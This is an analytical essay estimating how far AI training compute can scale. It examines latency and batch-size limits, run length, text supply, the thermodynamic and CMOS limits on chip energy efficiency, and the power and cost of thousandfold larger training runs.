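At six FLOP per parameter per token, training the largest feasible model takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, so doubling the batch size, or halving the number of layers or the delay, raises this limit fourfold. An error in any of these values also has a squared effect, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their estimate could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

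A separate calculation in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, the source of the 2024 supply estimate, put the limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP. It allowed batches that start at 60 million tokens, the size rumoured for GPT-4, and runs of up to nine months. But it assumed delays per layer about ten times as long, because messages would have to pass between many servers. The larger batches and longer runs raise the limit while the longer delays lower it, so the agreement between the two estimates is partly luck.

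Shorter delays would raise the limit, but latency has improved more slowly than any other relevant measure of hardware since 2017. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think technology like today's may allow at most a tenfold cut in latency, which would raise the limit a hundredfold.

### How large a batch can be

Larger batches are the most promising way past both limits. Each batch of text provides an estimate of which way the parameters should move, and a larger batch makes that estimate less noisy. Past a certain point, though, extra text barely improves it.

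Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, a study from the chip maker Cerebras, use a standard formula for this:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B/B*)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B*/B)

B is the batch size and B* is the *critical batch size*. At the critical size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. Tripling the batch from there doubles the number of tokens needed but cuts the number of steps by only a third.

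The critical size grows with the scale of training, and both limits depend on how fast it grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed, partly on theoretical grounds, that it rises with the sixth root of training compute. Measurements mostly suggest faster growth. Some are of the critical size and others of the *optimal* size, which gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of text, but the two grow at roughly comparable rates. The table assumes that a thousandfold step in compute uses 32 times as much text.

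| Estimate | Batch size grows with tokens, D, as | Growth per thousandfold step |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption | D^0.33 | 3.2x |
| Bergsma and colleagues, optimal size | D^0.38 | 3.8x |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024, critical size | D^0.47 | 5.1x |
| Schaipp, 2026, optimal size | D^0.57 | 7.1x |
| DeepSeek, 2024, optimal size | D^0.69 | 11x |

The DeepSeek figure comes from a comparison in Schaipp's *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026). *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports the standard finding that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the number of tokens, and adds that it rises during a run. A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them later.

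A run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4. Under the 2024 assumption, its batches would hold about 46 million tokens, and a three-month run would have 0.28 seconds for each step. Under the formula from Zhang and colleagues, the batches would hold 290 million tokens, and each step could take 1.8 seconds. According to Epoch AI, using the Zhang team's growth rate in the simulation moves the start of the efficiency loss from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph got 3 × 10³³ FLOP with DeepSeek's rate.

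The newer measurements make the 2024 assumption look cautious, but relying on them requires a long extrapolation. Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula to a model with 302 million parameters, less than a five-hundredth as many as GPT-3. The fits can also depend heavily on which runs are included. Schaipp used training runs that took nearly a million chip-hours. When he fitted the best batch sizes directly, leaving out the runs with the most text lowered the exponent from 0.58 to 0.47. His own formula, which is also fitted to runs with poorly chosen batch sizes, was more stable.

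*Sparse* models, which send each token through only part of the network, don't clearly help. If each token uses an eighth of the parameters and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter still holds, the same training compute gives a model with 2.8 times as many parameters, trained on 2.8 times as many tokens. Unless batches can also be 2.8 times as large, the run needs more steps and the latency wall moves closer, by up to a factor of eight. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that batches could grow just enough to cancel this out. Under that assumption, their simulation gives sparse models on H100s a somewhat higher efficiency threshold, 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but they found little research on how sparsity affects batch size.

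### One and two thousandfold steps from Grok 4

| Point | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Date at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1x | July 2025 |
| Efficiency falls, 2024 assumptions | 2 × 10²⁸ | 40x | Early 2028 |
| One thousandfold step | 5 × 10²⁹ | 1,000x | Mid-2030 |
| Efficiency falls, faster batch growth | 3 × 10³⁰ | 6,000x | Late 2031 |
| Latency wall | 2 × 10³¹ | 40,000x | Early 2033 |
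| Two thousandfold steps | 5 × 10³² | 1 million x | Mid-2035 |

The first step is well short of the latency wall, but it may be 25 times past the point where efficiency starts to fall. The estimate of 40 million H100-equivalents for this run is based on 40% utilisation. If time spent waiting cut utilisation to 20%, the run would need 80 million. That would be 12% of the world's chips if supply keeps growing 2.5x a year, or 29% if spending levels off as analysts expect. Better networks or larger batches would avoid most of this loss, and developers won't need either until about 2028.

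The second step is 25 times past the latency wall. Because of the square in the formula, a fivefold improvement would be enough, such as batches five times larger for the same number of layers. But at 2024 rental prices for H100s, even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars, so cost is likely to limit developers before latency does. The simulation leaves out chip failures, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect to be difficult but manageable when a run uses a million chips or more.

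### How long a run can last

Longer runs raise training compute without adding chips, and they raise the limit that latency sets on a run's size. In a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute, Epoch AI found that run length had grown 26% to 50% a year and expected growth to slow to 10% to 20% a year through 2030. Many runs already take more than 100 days, and developers want to release new models often.

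Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, first calculated how long a run can usefully last, and put the limit at 14 to 15 months. In simplified form, suppose a developer has a fixed release date and must choose when to start. Starting t years earlier gives t years of training, but with older technology. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g a year, then:

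effective compute ∝ t × g^(−t), which is greatest when t = 1/ln(g)

In its later update, Epoch AI used gains of 3x a year from algorithms and 1.35x from chips, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms instead improve 10x a year, the best length falls to 4.6 months. Faster algorithmic progress therefore favors shorter runs, which may slow the growth of raw compute.

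Lengthening training runs from 100 days to 8.6 months would multiply compute by only 2.6, compared with 5.4 if run length grew for five years at its past rate of 1.4x per year. The table shows total training compute if run length grows more slowly and everything else keeps growing at the same rate.

| Growth in run length per year | Growth in training compute per year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
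| 1.4x | 4.0x | 1,000x |
| 1.2x | 3.4x | 460x |
| 1.1x | 3.1x | 300x |
| None | 2.8x | 190x |

Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster. To keep compute growing 4x a year while runs lengthen by 10% to 20% a year, the computing power in use at one time would have to grow 3.3x to 3.6x a year, well above the 2.5x growth in chip sales.

### Whether there is enough text

The Chinchilla law also gives the amount of text a larger run needs. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is about 0.3 × D², where D is the number of training tokens.

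| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as for Grok 4 | 2 trillion | 41 trillion |
| One thousandfold step | 65 trillion | 1.3 quadrillion |
| Two thousandfold steps | 2 quadrillion | 41 quadrillion |

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of deduplicated text. The figure could be as low as 100 trillion for collections that already exist, or as high as 3 quadrillion with private data. Training once on all 500 trillion tokens would support a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a size the thousandfold rate reaches in early 2029. Even if the web grows 50% by 2030, as Epoch AI projected, it will hold little more than half the text needed for the first step.

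Much of that text is also poor. FineWeb, a well-known training dataset, contains only about 15% of the text it was filtered from. A filter that strict would leave about 110 trillion of the 750 trillion tokens expected in 2030, and a model would have to train on them nearly twelve times to reach 1.3 quadrillion. The twelfth pass would presumably improve the model much less than the first.

Images and video could add around 400 trillion tokens and audio perhaps 50 to 100 trillion. Including these, and with wide allowances for quality and repetition, Epoch AI estimated that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens would be available by 2030. The first step falls within this range, but the second needs twice its upper end. Researchers are also uncertain how much training on video improves a model's ability to write or reason.

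Developers can also have models write training text. Epoch AI considered a case where an existing model writes text for a new one with ten times its training compute. The older model works step by step, using ten times as much computation on each answer, and Epoch AI assumed that this makes its answers as good as the larger model's. Writing the text then takes about as much compute as training on it, so the total doubles. At the thousandfold rate, that is six months of growth. The calculation is speculative, and Epoch AI warned that models trained too heavily on their own output might stop improving or get worse.

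By 2025, developers were training models such as Qwen3 partly on synthetic text and using reinforcement learning to build reasoning models. Reinforcement learning requires problems and a way to mark the answers, but much less new text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that compute can keep growing with these methods even if human-written data grows much more slowly than its recent 2.7x a year. An earlier system, AlphaGo Zero, used roughly 100 times as much compute to play its practice games as to learn from them.

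I find this convincing for raw compute, because a developer can always run more attempts, but less convincing for capability. Automatic marking works well for mathematics and code, but less well for judgement, where METR found models weaker. If most of the gain in pre-training comes from better data, as Patel and Han found, a larger supply of mediocre text would be a poor substitute. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop a thousandfold larger run, but it could make the run less useful than the scaling law predicts.

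### Training in several places

A run that needs more power than one site can supply has to be split across several sites. Data parallelism suits this best, because each site can keep a complete copy of the network and exchange results only once per step. The more frequent exchanges within and between layers stay inside each site.

Epoch AI tested the idea on an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre joining data centres across the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each exchange needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run therefore has time for about 240 million exchanges. With batches of 60 million tokens, the run could reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, more than a hundred times the first thousandfold step.

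Distance is a bigger problem for short runs with small batches. In the three-month run with 0.28 seconds per step, a delay of 110 milliseconds would take up about 40% of every step. With the larger batches that Zhang and colleagues' formula allows, the same delay would take up 6%.

The sites also need enough network capacity to send all the results. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, one exchange through a single top-end network switch of 2024 would take about five seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can add switches in parallel and lay more fibre, which costs little compared with the chips. Epoch AI expected the links available by 2030 to support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and the first thousandfold step is near the bottom of that range.

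Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI. Reinforcement learning should make this easier, because separate sites can generate attempts without exchanging results at every layer. But it also adds a delay, because a model writes its answer one token at a time. If an attempt takes an hour, the developer has to either wait an hour before the model can learn from it or let the model learn from attempts by an older version of itself.

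## How to find the physical limits of computing hardware

The estimate that a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 11 to 15 GW assumes that chips will keep doing more computation with each joule of energy. (A joule is what one watt delivers in a second.) An H100 draws 700 watts and does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit FLOP/s, so each FLOP takes:

700 / (2 × 10¹⁵) = 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules

That figure has been falling for decades, but physics limits how low it can go for ordinary chips. How much further it can fall depends on what kind of computer people build. All the gains below are in raw computation per joule, not effective compute or capability.

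### How fast efficiency improves

Epoch AI found that the peak FLOP/s per watt of the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train neural networks grew about 1.28x a year between 2010 and 2024. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* gives nearly the same rate, a doubling every three years. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers only leading chips, including Google's TPUs, and reports a doubling every two years.

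Computers once improved faster than either. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling of energy efficiency every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000 and every 2.7 years since.

| Hardware | Growth per year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|
| All computers, 1946–2000 | 1.59x | 10x |
| All computers since 2000 | 1.29x | 3.6x |
| GPUs used for training, 2010–2024 | 1.28x | 3.4x |
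| Nvidia's A100 (2020) to its B200 (2024) | 1.3x | 4x |
| Leading AI chips | 1.4x | 5.4x |

The last row of the table is the least certain. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) says both that the efficiency of leading chips grows 40% a year and that it doubles every 2.7 years, but growth of 40% a year would double it in about two years. It also says that the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which is closer to the slower rate. For a single figure, about 1.3x a year is the better choice.

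Saving power outside the chips can't improve efficiency much. GPUs take about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Even if servers, networks and cooling needed no power, a data centre would do only 2.5 times as much computation per joule.

### Where the energy goes

A transistor is a switch that opens or closes when charge flows onto its control terminal, called the gate. In CMOS, the technology behind nearly all current chips, the circuit later drains that charge, and its energy turns into heat. To change the signal on a wire, the chip likewise has to charge or drain the wire's whole length, which takes energy proportional to the length and to the square of the voltage.

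Ho and colleagues collected typical energy costs for these operations. A femtojoule (fJ) is 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

| Operation | Energy (fJ) |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1 to 100 |
| One 16-bit FLOP, arithmetic only | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | about 5,000 |

Fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than calculating with it. Reading an 8-bit number from DRAM takes 40,000 fJ, more than 100 times what an H100 uses for an 8-bit FLOP, so a chip has to use each number it fetches in many calculations. The H100 uses about 700 fJ for a 16-bit FLOP. If 150 fJ of that goes to arithmetic, a chip that used no energy on moving data or on control circuits would be at most 4.7 times as efficient.

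Wires came to use more energy than transistors because they benefited less from miniaturisation. As engineers shrank transistors, each one needed less charge. The charge needed per millimetre of wire hardly changed, though, and chips grew to contain kilometres of wire. A 2004 study found that wires accounted for about half of the energy a processor uses for switching, and Ho and colleagues think the share has grown since.

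Leakage, the current that flows through transistors when switched off, once looked like a worse problem. In the early 2000s, the industry forecast that leakage would overtake every other use of power in a chip within a few years. At the leakage rates of older, flat transistors, the 80 billion transistors in an H100 would waste 520 watts. In the 2010s, chip makers moved to FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and shuts off the current better. At the leakage rate measured in one FinFET design, the same number of transistors would waste about a hundredth of a watt. The forecasters had correctly extrapolated a limit of flat transistors, which engineers then replaced.

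### The Landauer limit

One limit holds for any transistor design. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. A standard thought experiment shows how much heat.

Suppose a box contains a single gas molecule, and the molecule's position stores a bit: 0 if it is in the left half, 1 if it is in the right. To erase the bit, someone pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule has to be in the left half, wherever it started. The molecule pushes back with a pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature and V is the volume. Halving the volume takes:

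work = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V/2 to V = kT ln 2

If the temperature stays constant, the molecule's energy doesn't change, so all the work must leave the box as heat. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, that is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Erasing a bit with less energy would violate the second law of thermodynamics. Cooling the computer doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because a refrigerator has to pump the heat out into the warm room, and even a perfect one would use as much energy as the cooling saved.

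An H100 uses about 120 million times this minimum for each 8-bit FLOP, but a conventional chip cannot eliminate most of that excess.

A FLOP erases more than one bit. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and then discarding them erases up to 16 bits, according to the forum post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. That alone cuts the gap to under 8 million. Real circuits erase many more bits, because they calculate in small stages and every gate overwrites its previous output.

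A conventional chip also needs far more than the minimum energy to store a bit reliably. The chance that random heat flips a bit is roughly e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy holding the bit in place. If E is only kT ln 2, that chance is one half, and the bit stores nothing. An H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle, it makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second, and keeping errors down to one a second requires:

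E = kT × ln(1.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 44 kT ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules

That is about 60 times the Landauer limit for every switch, before counting any wires.

Confusing the Landauer limit with the limits of real chips can lead to badly wrong dates for when hardware will stop improving. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* predicted in 2017 that shrinking transistors would reach the Landauer limit around 2021 or 2022. The H100, released in 2022, still used eight orders of magnitude more energy per operation than that limit.

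### The limit for present transistor technology

Ho and colleagues estimated a more useful limit, the best efficiency that conventional CMOS chips could ever reach. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per transistor switch and N is the number of switches per FLOP. Each switch charges one wire. C is the wire's capacitance per metre (the charge a metre holds per volt), L is the length of each wire and V is the voltage. The calculation omits leakage because it was negligible in nearly all the cases studied.

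| Quantity | Best case | Worst case | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ |
| Switches per 4-bit FLOP | 30 | 3,000 | – |
| Capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Wire length per switch (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 | about 240 |
| Voltage | 0.1 | 0.6 | about 0.7 |

The number of switches comes from a published design for a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs 368 transistors, which Ho and colleagues rounded down to 300 to allow for a tighter layout. Typically about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch in each cycle, so the best case is 30. The worst case assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits add ten times as many again. Ho and colleagues estimated from the H100's transistor count that its overhead is about that large.

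In the middle of these ranges, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP. The simulation drew values at random from the full ranges and gave a typical total of about twice the sum of those two figures, because an unfavorable value for either one raises the total a lot. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOP per joule.

To compare this with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy for a multiplication rises with the square of the number of bits. The limit for 16-bit numbers is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. For 8-bit numbers, the limit is about 400 times the H100's efficiency, because halving the number of bits raises the limit fourfold but the H100's efficiency only twofold.

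The factor of 120 million between the H100 and the Landauer limit can now be split up.

| Step | Energy (joules) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, one bit | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | – |
| One reliable transistor switch | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 60x |
| 300 switches for a 4-bit FLOP | 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 300x |
| Adding the wires | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2x |
| Allowing for the full ranges | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2x |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 4-bit | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4x |
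| H100, 8-bit | 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 410x |

Conventional chips at that precision can improve by only the last factor, which is less than a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

The estimate is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation). Counting from the H100's release in 2022, the remaining gain at constant 16-bit precision would last this long:

| Remaining gain | Years at 1.28x | Years at 1.4x |
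|---|---|---|
| 41x (low) | 15 | 11 |
| 207x (central) | 22 | 16 |
| 1,040x (high) | 28 | 21 |

On the central estimate, chips would reach the limit between 2038 and 2044, after improving less than a thousandfold.

Reaching the central estimate at the present pace would be hard, because it relies on several difficult improvements at once. It assumes that the voltage falls from 0.7 to about 0.25 volts, which would cut the energy for wires eightfold. But low voltages make leakage worse and slow transistors down, and one study that Ho and colleagues cite argues that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts, which would cut the energy only twofold. The central estimate also assumes wires a fifth as long as today's, with a third of the capacitance per metre, although capacitance per metre has barely changed in 15 years.

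The chip industry's 2022 roadmap projects that by 2037 the voltage will fall to 0.6 volts and the spacing between gates will shrink from 48 to 38 nanometres. If wires shorten in proportion, the energy needed to charge each one will fall by a factor of only 1.7, whereas continuing the trend of 1.28x a year would require a 40x gain in efficiency over 15 years. The rest would have to come from charging fewer wires per FLOP, through more specialised circuits or lower precision. The trend could therefore slow well before chips come near the physical limit.

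The limit also caps how cheap computation can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. If chips were free, a dollar would buy 11 times as much computation. If they were also 207 times as efficient, it would buy about 2,300 times as much. Price-performance would reach that point in 25 years at the growth rate used earlier, 1.37x a year. Going further would take cheaper electricity or a different kind of computer.

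### Whether the brain is near the limit

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so people often cite it as evidence of how efficient hardware could be. Its energy per FLOP depends on how much computation it does, which Carlsmith estimates is plausibly between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The last column of the table uses the limit for 4-bit numbers because several estimates of the precision of the brain's signals are about 4 bits.

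| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Joules per FLOP | Compared with an H100 at 8 bits | Compared with the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | uses 6 times as much | 9,400 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | uses a 17th as much | 94 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | uses a 1,750th as much | about the same |

So the brain could be less efficient than a chip from 2022 or as efficient as a conventional chip can ever be. On the central estimate, chips will match the brain in the early 2030s if their efficiency keeps growing 1.28x to 1.4x a year, and they could then become about a hundred times more efficient.

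Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency*, a forum post, that the brain is already close to the practical limits. He says that a synapse in effect multiplies using an analogue signal, which takes far more energy than flipping a bit, and that most of the brain's energy goes into its wiring. He once put neurons about one order of magnitude above the Landauer limit, while Yudkowsky put them about six orders above it. According to *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines*, Anders Sandberg, who has also studied the question, was unsure of the number but saw plenty of room to improve on nature.

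The reply to Cannell, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, accepts much of his engineering but disputes his conclusions. A reliable bit needs a large store of energy, but the laws of physics don't require a computer to dissipate that energy each time the bit changes, or to use analogue signals. Moving a bit doesn't require a minimum amount of energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

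Cannell answered that conventional computers and the brain do throw the energy away, and that he had only meant conventional computers. He agreed that he should have said so more consistently. That qualification removes much of the disagreement. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses 7 million times the Landauer limit per FLOP, which is close to Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude. Cannell is right about conventional computers only if the brain does closer to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and nobody knows whether it does.

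Cannell cares about the answer because it affects whether AI could improve suddenly. If the brain is near the limit, engineers will have used up most of the possible gains by the time they match it, and AI couldn't quickly make its own hardware vastly better. One critic replied that a developer can simply build more chips, and Cannell answered that even a tenfold increase in production takes time. Over a period of years, the critic's point is stronger. An animal has to find food for its brain and keep it cool, but a data centre's operator only has to buy electricity, and Colossus 2's 946 MW is enough power for 47 million brains.

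### What could go further

Some proposed improvements would help chips approach the CMOS limit, while others would get past it. Ho and colleagues counted only short wires, like those inside an arithmetic unit, so they already assume that fetching data takes almost no energy. Their 207-fold gain therefore includes any gain from shorter or better connections between memory and logic, and the two can't be multiplied together.

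*Three-dimensional stacking* shortens the connections by putting layers of circuits on top of one another. Cutting a chip into four layers halves its width and roughly halves its longest wires. The obstacle is heat. An H100 already gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre, and four such layers would have to shed nearly four times as much through the same area. ZURB's *The chips under your AI features just got political* mentions a stacked-transistor design from IBM that could cut data centres' energy use by up to 70%. That would make them about 3.3 times as efficient, equal to about five years of the present trend, but the figure is a second-hand projection, not a measurement.

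An *optical link* sends light instead of charging a wire. Converting the signal to light and back takes energy, but a longer link takes very little more. That makes light attractive between chips and servers, where sending a bit now takes 1,000 to 10,000 fJ. Light is much less useful inside a chip because, as Cannell notes, its wavelength makes optical parts far too bulky to replace the short wires that use most of the energy. Superconducting wires would avoid the size problem, but they need strong cooling.

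*Lower precision* has the best record so far. Ho and colleagues' square law suggests that halving the number of bits could make a chip four times as efficient, compared with twice as efficient for the H100. Going from an H100 at 16 bits to the CMOS limit at 4 bits would improve efficiency by 207 × 16, or about 3,300x, though part of that gain comes from counting smaller operations. But few halvings are left, and Epoch AI thinks developers have already taken most of the easy gains.

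*In-memory computing* does the multiplication where each parameter is stored, usually with *analogue* signals. The parameter sets how easily a device conducts, the input is a voltage, and the current that flows is their product. Joining the outputs of many devices adds their currents, which completes the most common calculation in a neural network without fetching any parameters. Training is harder than running a finished model because the chip has to rewrite all the parameters at every step.

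Noise limits how precise an analogue signal can be. A signal made of n electrons varies at random by about √n, so distinguishing the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes about 256², or 65,000, electrons. Each further bit of precision quadruples that number. Cannell estimates that an 8-bit analogue multiplication needs about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. That is a few hundred times less than an H100 uses, but no better than the CMOS limit for 8-bit digital numbers. At 4 bits, the analogue signal would need 1/256 as much energy, while the digital limit would fall only fourfold. Analogue chips are therefore most promising for networks that can work at very low precision, provided the circuits that convert signals to and from digital form don't use up the energy saved.

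Only *reversible computing* could go below the Landauer limit. A reversible computer undoes its intermediate results by running the calculation backwards, rather than erasing them, and recovers most of the charge instead of draining it away as heat. Ho and colleagues left reversible computing out of their estimate because it would require substantially redesigning the circuits, partly to make signals arrive at the right times. Cannell says that engineers disagree about whether it is practical and that hardly anyone works on it.

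Cost is a further obstacle. To recover the charge, the circuit has to move it slowly, and the energy lost is roughly proportional to the speed. A chip that runs ten times slower would waste about a tenth as much energy per operation, but the owner would need ten chips to do the same work. At 2023 prices, that would save $2,700 of electricity over five years but add $270,000 for nine more H100s. Chips would have to become about 100 times cheaper relative to electricity before this saved money.

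## How to project one, two and three more thousandfold steps

Conventional chips could one day do a few hundred times as much computation per joule as an H100. Three more thousandfold steps would multiply raw training compute by a billion, so better efficiency can cover only a small part of that increase. The rest would have to come from more chips and the power and money to run them.

### The inputs

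| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting run | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, July 2025 |
| Growth in raw compute | 1,000x every five years |
| Length of run | 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds |
| Peak speed per H100-equivalent | 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, with 8-bit numbers |
| Utilisation | 40% |
| Power per H100-equivalent, mid-2026 | 850 watts |
| Gain in energy efficiency | 1.28x to 1.4x a year |
| Hardware cost per H100-equivalent, mid-2026 | $32,000 |
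| Gain in price-performance | 1.37x to 1.49x a year |

The power and cost figures come from the largest site, Colossus 2. In August 2026 it had 1.112 million H100-equivalents, 946 MW of power and a capital cost of $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). That is 850 watts and $32,000 per H100-equivalent. The site has since grown to 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW, according to Epoch AI. That is about 845 watts per H100-equivalent, so the newer figures don't change the projection.

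We can roughly check the efficiency gain against Colossus 1, the older site next door. Figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) imply that it needs about 1,230 watts per H100-equivalent, 1.45 times as much as Colossus 2. Its chips arrived a little over a year earlier on average, so the difference fits a gain of 1.3x to 1.4x a year. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives 1.34x for leading AI supercomputers. But the check is weak, because only about 80% of such power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

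### Three steps in raw compute

For the first step, the calculation is:

5 × 10²⁹ / (2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 72 million H100-equivalents

72 million × 850 watts ≈ 61 GW at the efficiency of mid-2026

61 GW / 1.4⁴ ≈ 16 GW, and 61 GW / 1.28⁴ ≈ 23 GW

Each later step multiplies the compute by 1,000 and allows five more years of better chips. A terawatt (TW) is 1,000 GW.

| | Mid-2030 | Mid-2035 | Mid-2040 |
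|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10³² | 5 × 10³⁵ |
| H100-equivalents | 72 million | 72 billion | 72 trillion |
| Power | 16 to 23 GW | 3.0 to 6.7 TW | 550 to 1,900 TW |
| Hardware cost | $470 to $660 billion | $64 to $137 trillion | $9 to $28 quadrillion |

The first step is enormous but conceivable. A single run would need at least as much power as all 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks, which have 15.7 GW between them. Cooling and other overheads would add 20% to 50%. The largest site now planned, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028, and the run would need seven to ten sites of that size. Lengthening the run to six months would reduce the requirement to 40 million H100-equivalents and 9 to 13 GW.

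The 72 million chips would be 11% of the world's supply at the start of 2030 if deliveries keep growing 2.5x a year. If spending levels off as analysts expect, the chips would be 26% of the supply, which is the largest share for one training run in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate.

The second step needs more electric power than the whole world now uses. World demand is about 23,000 terawatt-hours a year, according to Epoch AI, or 2.6 TW on average. Stretching the run over a year would lower the power it needs, but it would still consume 7,000 to 16,000 terawatt-hours, or 30% to 70% of what the world uses in a year.

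Chips and money would also run out before 2035. If deliveries grow 2.5x a year, the world would have about 66 billion H100-equivalents at the start of 2035, fewer than this one run requires. The hardware would cost at least half of the world's yearly output, and possibly more than all of it. The run would also exceed the latency wall by a factor of 25.

Physical limits alone don't rule out the second step. At the central estimate of the limit for conventional chips, 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per 8-bit FLOP, the step would take only 49 GW. But Colossus 2, servers included, uses about 500 times that much energy per FLOP, and on present trends hardware would not reach that efficiency until about 2045 at the earliest.

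The third step fails even with perfect conventional chips, which would need 49 TW at the same limit. People use energy of all kinds, including fuel for cars and heating, at a rate of roughly 20 TW. If chip efficiency follows present trends until 2040, the step would need about 30 to 100 times those 20 TW. Only much lower precision or a different kind of computer, such as a reversible one, could change this.

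### Which input matters most

Each row of the next table varies one input and holds the others fixed. The last three columns show how many times more power a run needs at one end of that input's range than at the other.

| Input | Range | Mid-2030 | Mid-2035 | Mid-2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in raw compute | 2.5x to 5x a year | 32x | 1,000x | 33,000x |
| Largest run in mid-2026 | 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 13x | 13x | 13x |
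| Length of run | 100 to 262 days | 2.6x | 2.6x | 2.6x |
| Utilisation | 20% to 40% | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Number format | 8-bit or 16-bit | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Power of Colossus 2 | 1.4x higher or lower | 2x | 2x | 2x |
| Gain in efficiency | 1.28x to 1.4x a year | 1.4x | 2.2x | 3.5x |

The growth rate matters far more than any other input because an error in it compounds over the whole period. Errors in utilisation or run length change the result by the same factor however long the projection runs. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend it on whether compute will grow 2.5x or 4x a year rather than on the exact efficiency of the next chip.

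Slower growth would delay the power problem but not remove it. At 2.5x a year, the first step would arrive in early 2033 instead of mid-2030. It would need less power, 7 to 12 GW, because chips would have had longer to improve. The second step would arrive in 2040 and need 0.5 to 1.9 TW, so a single training run would use at least a fifth of the world's present electricity use, though less than all of it.

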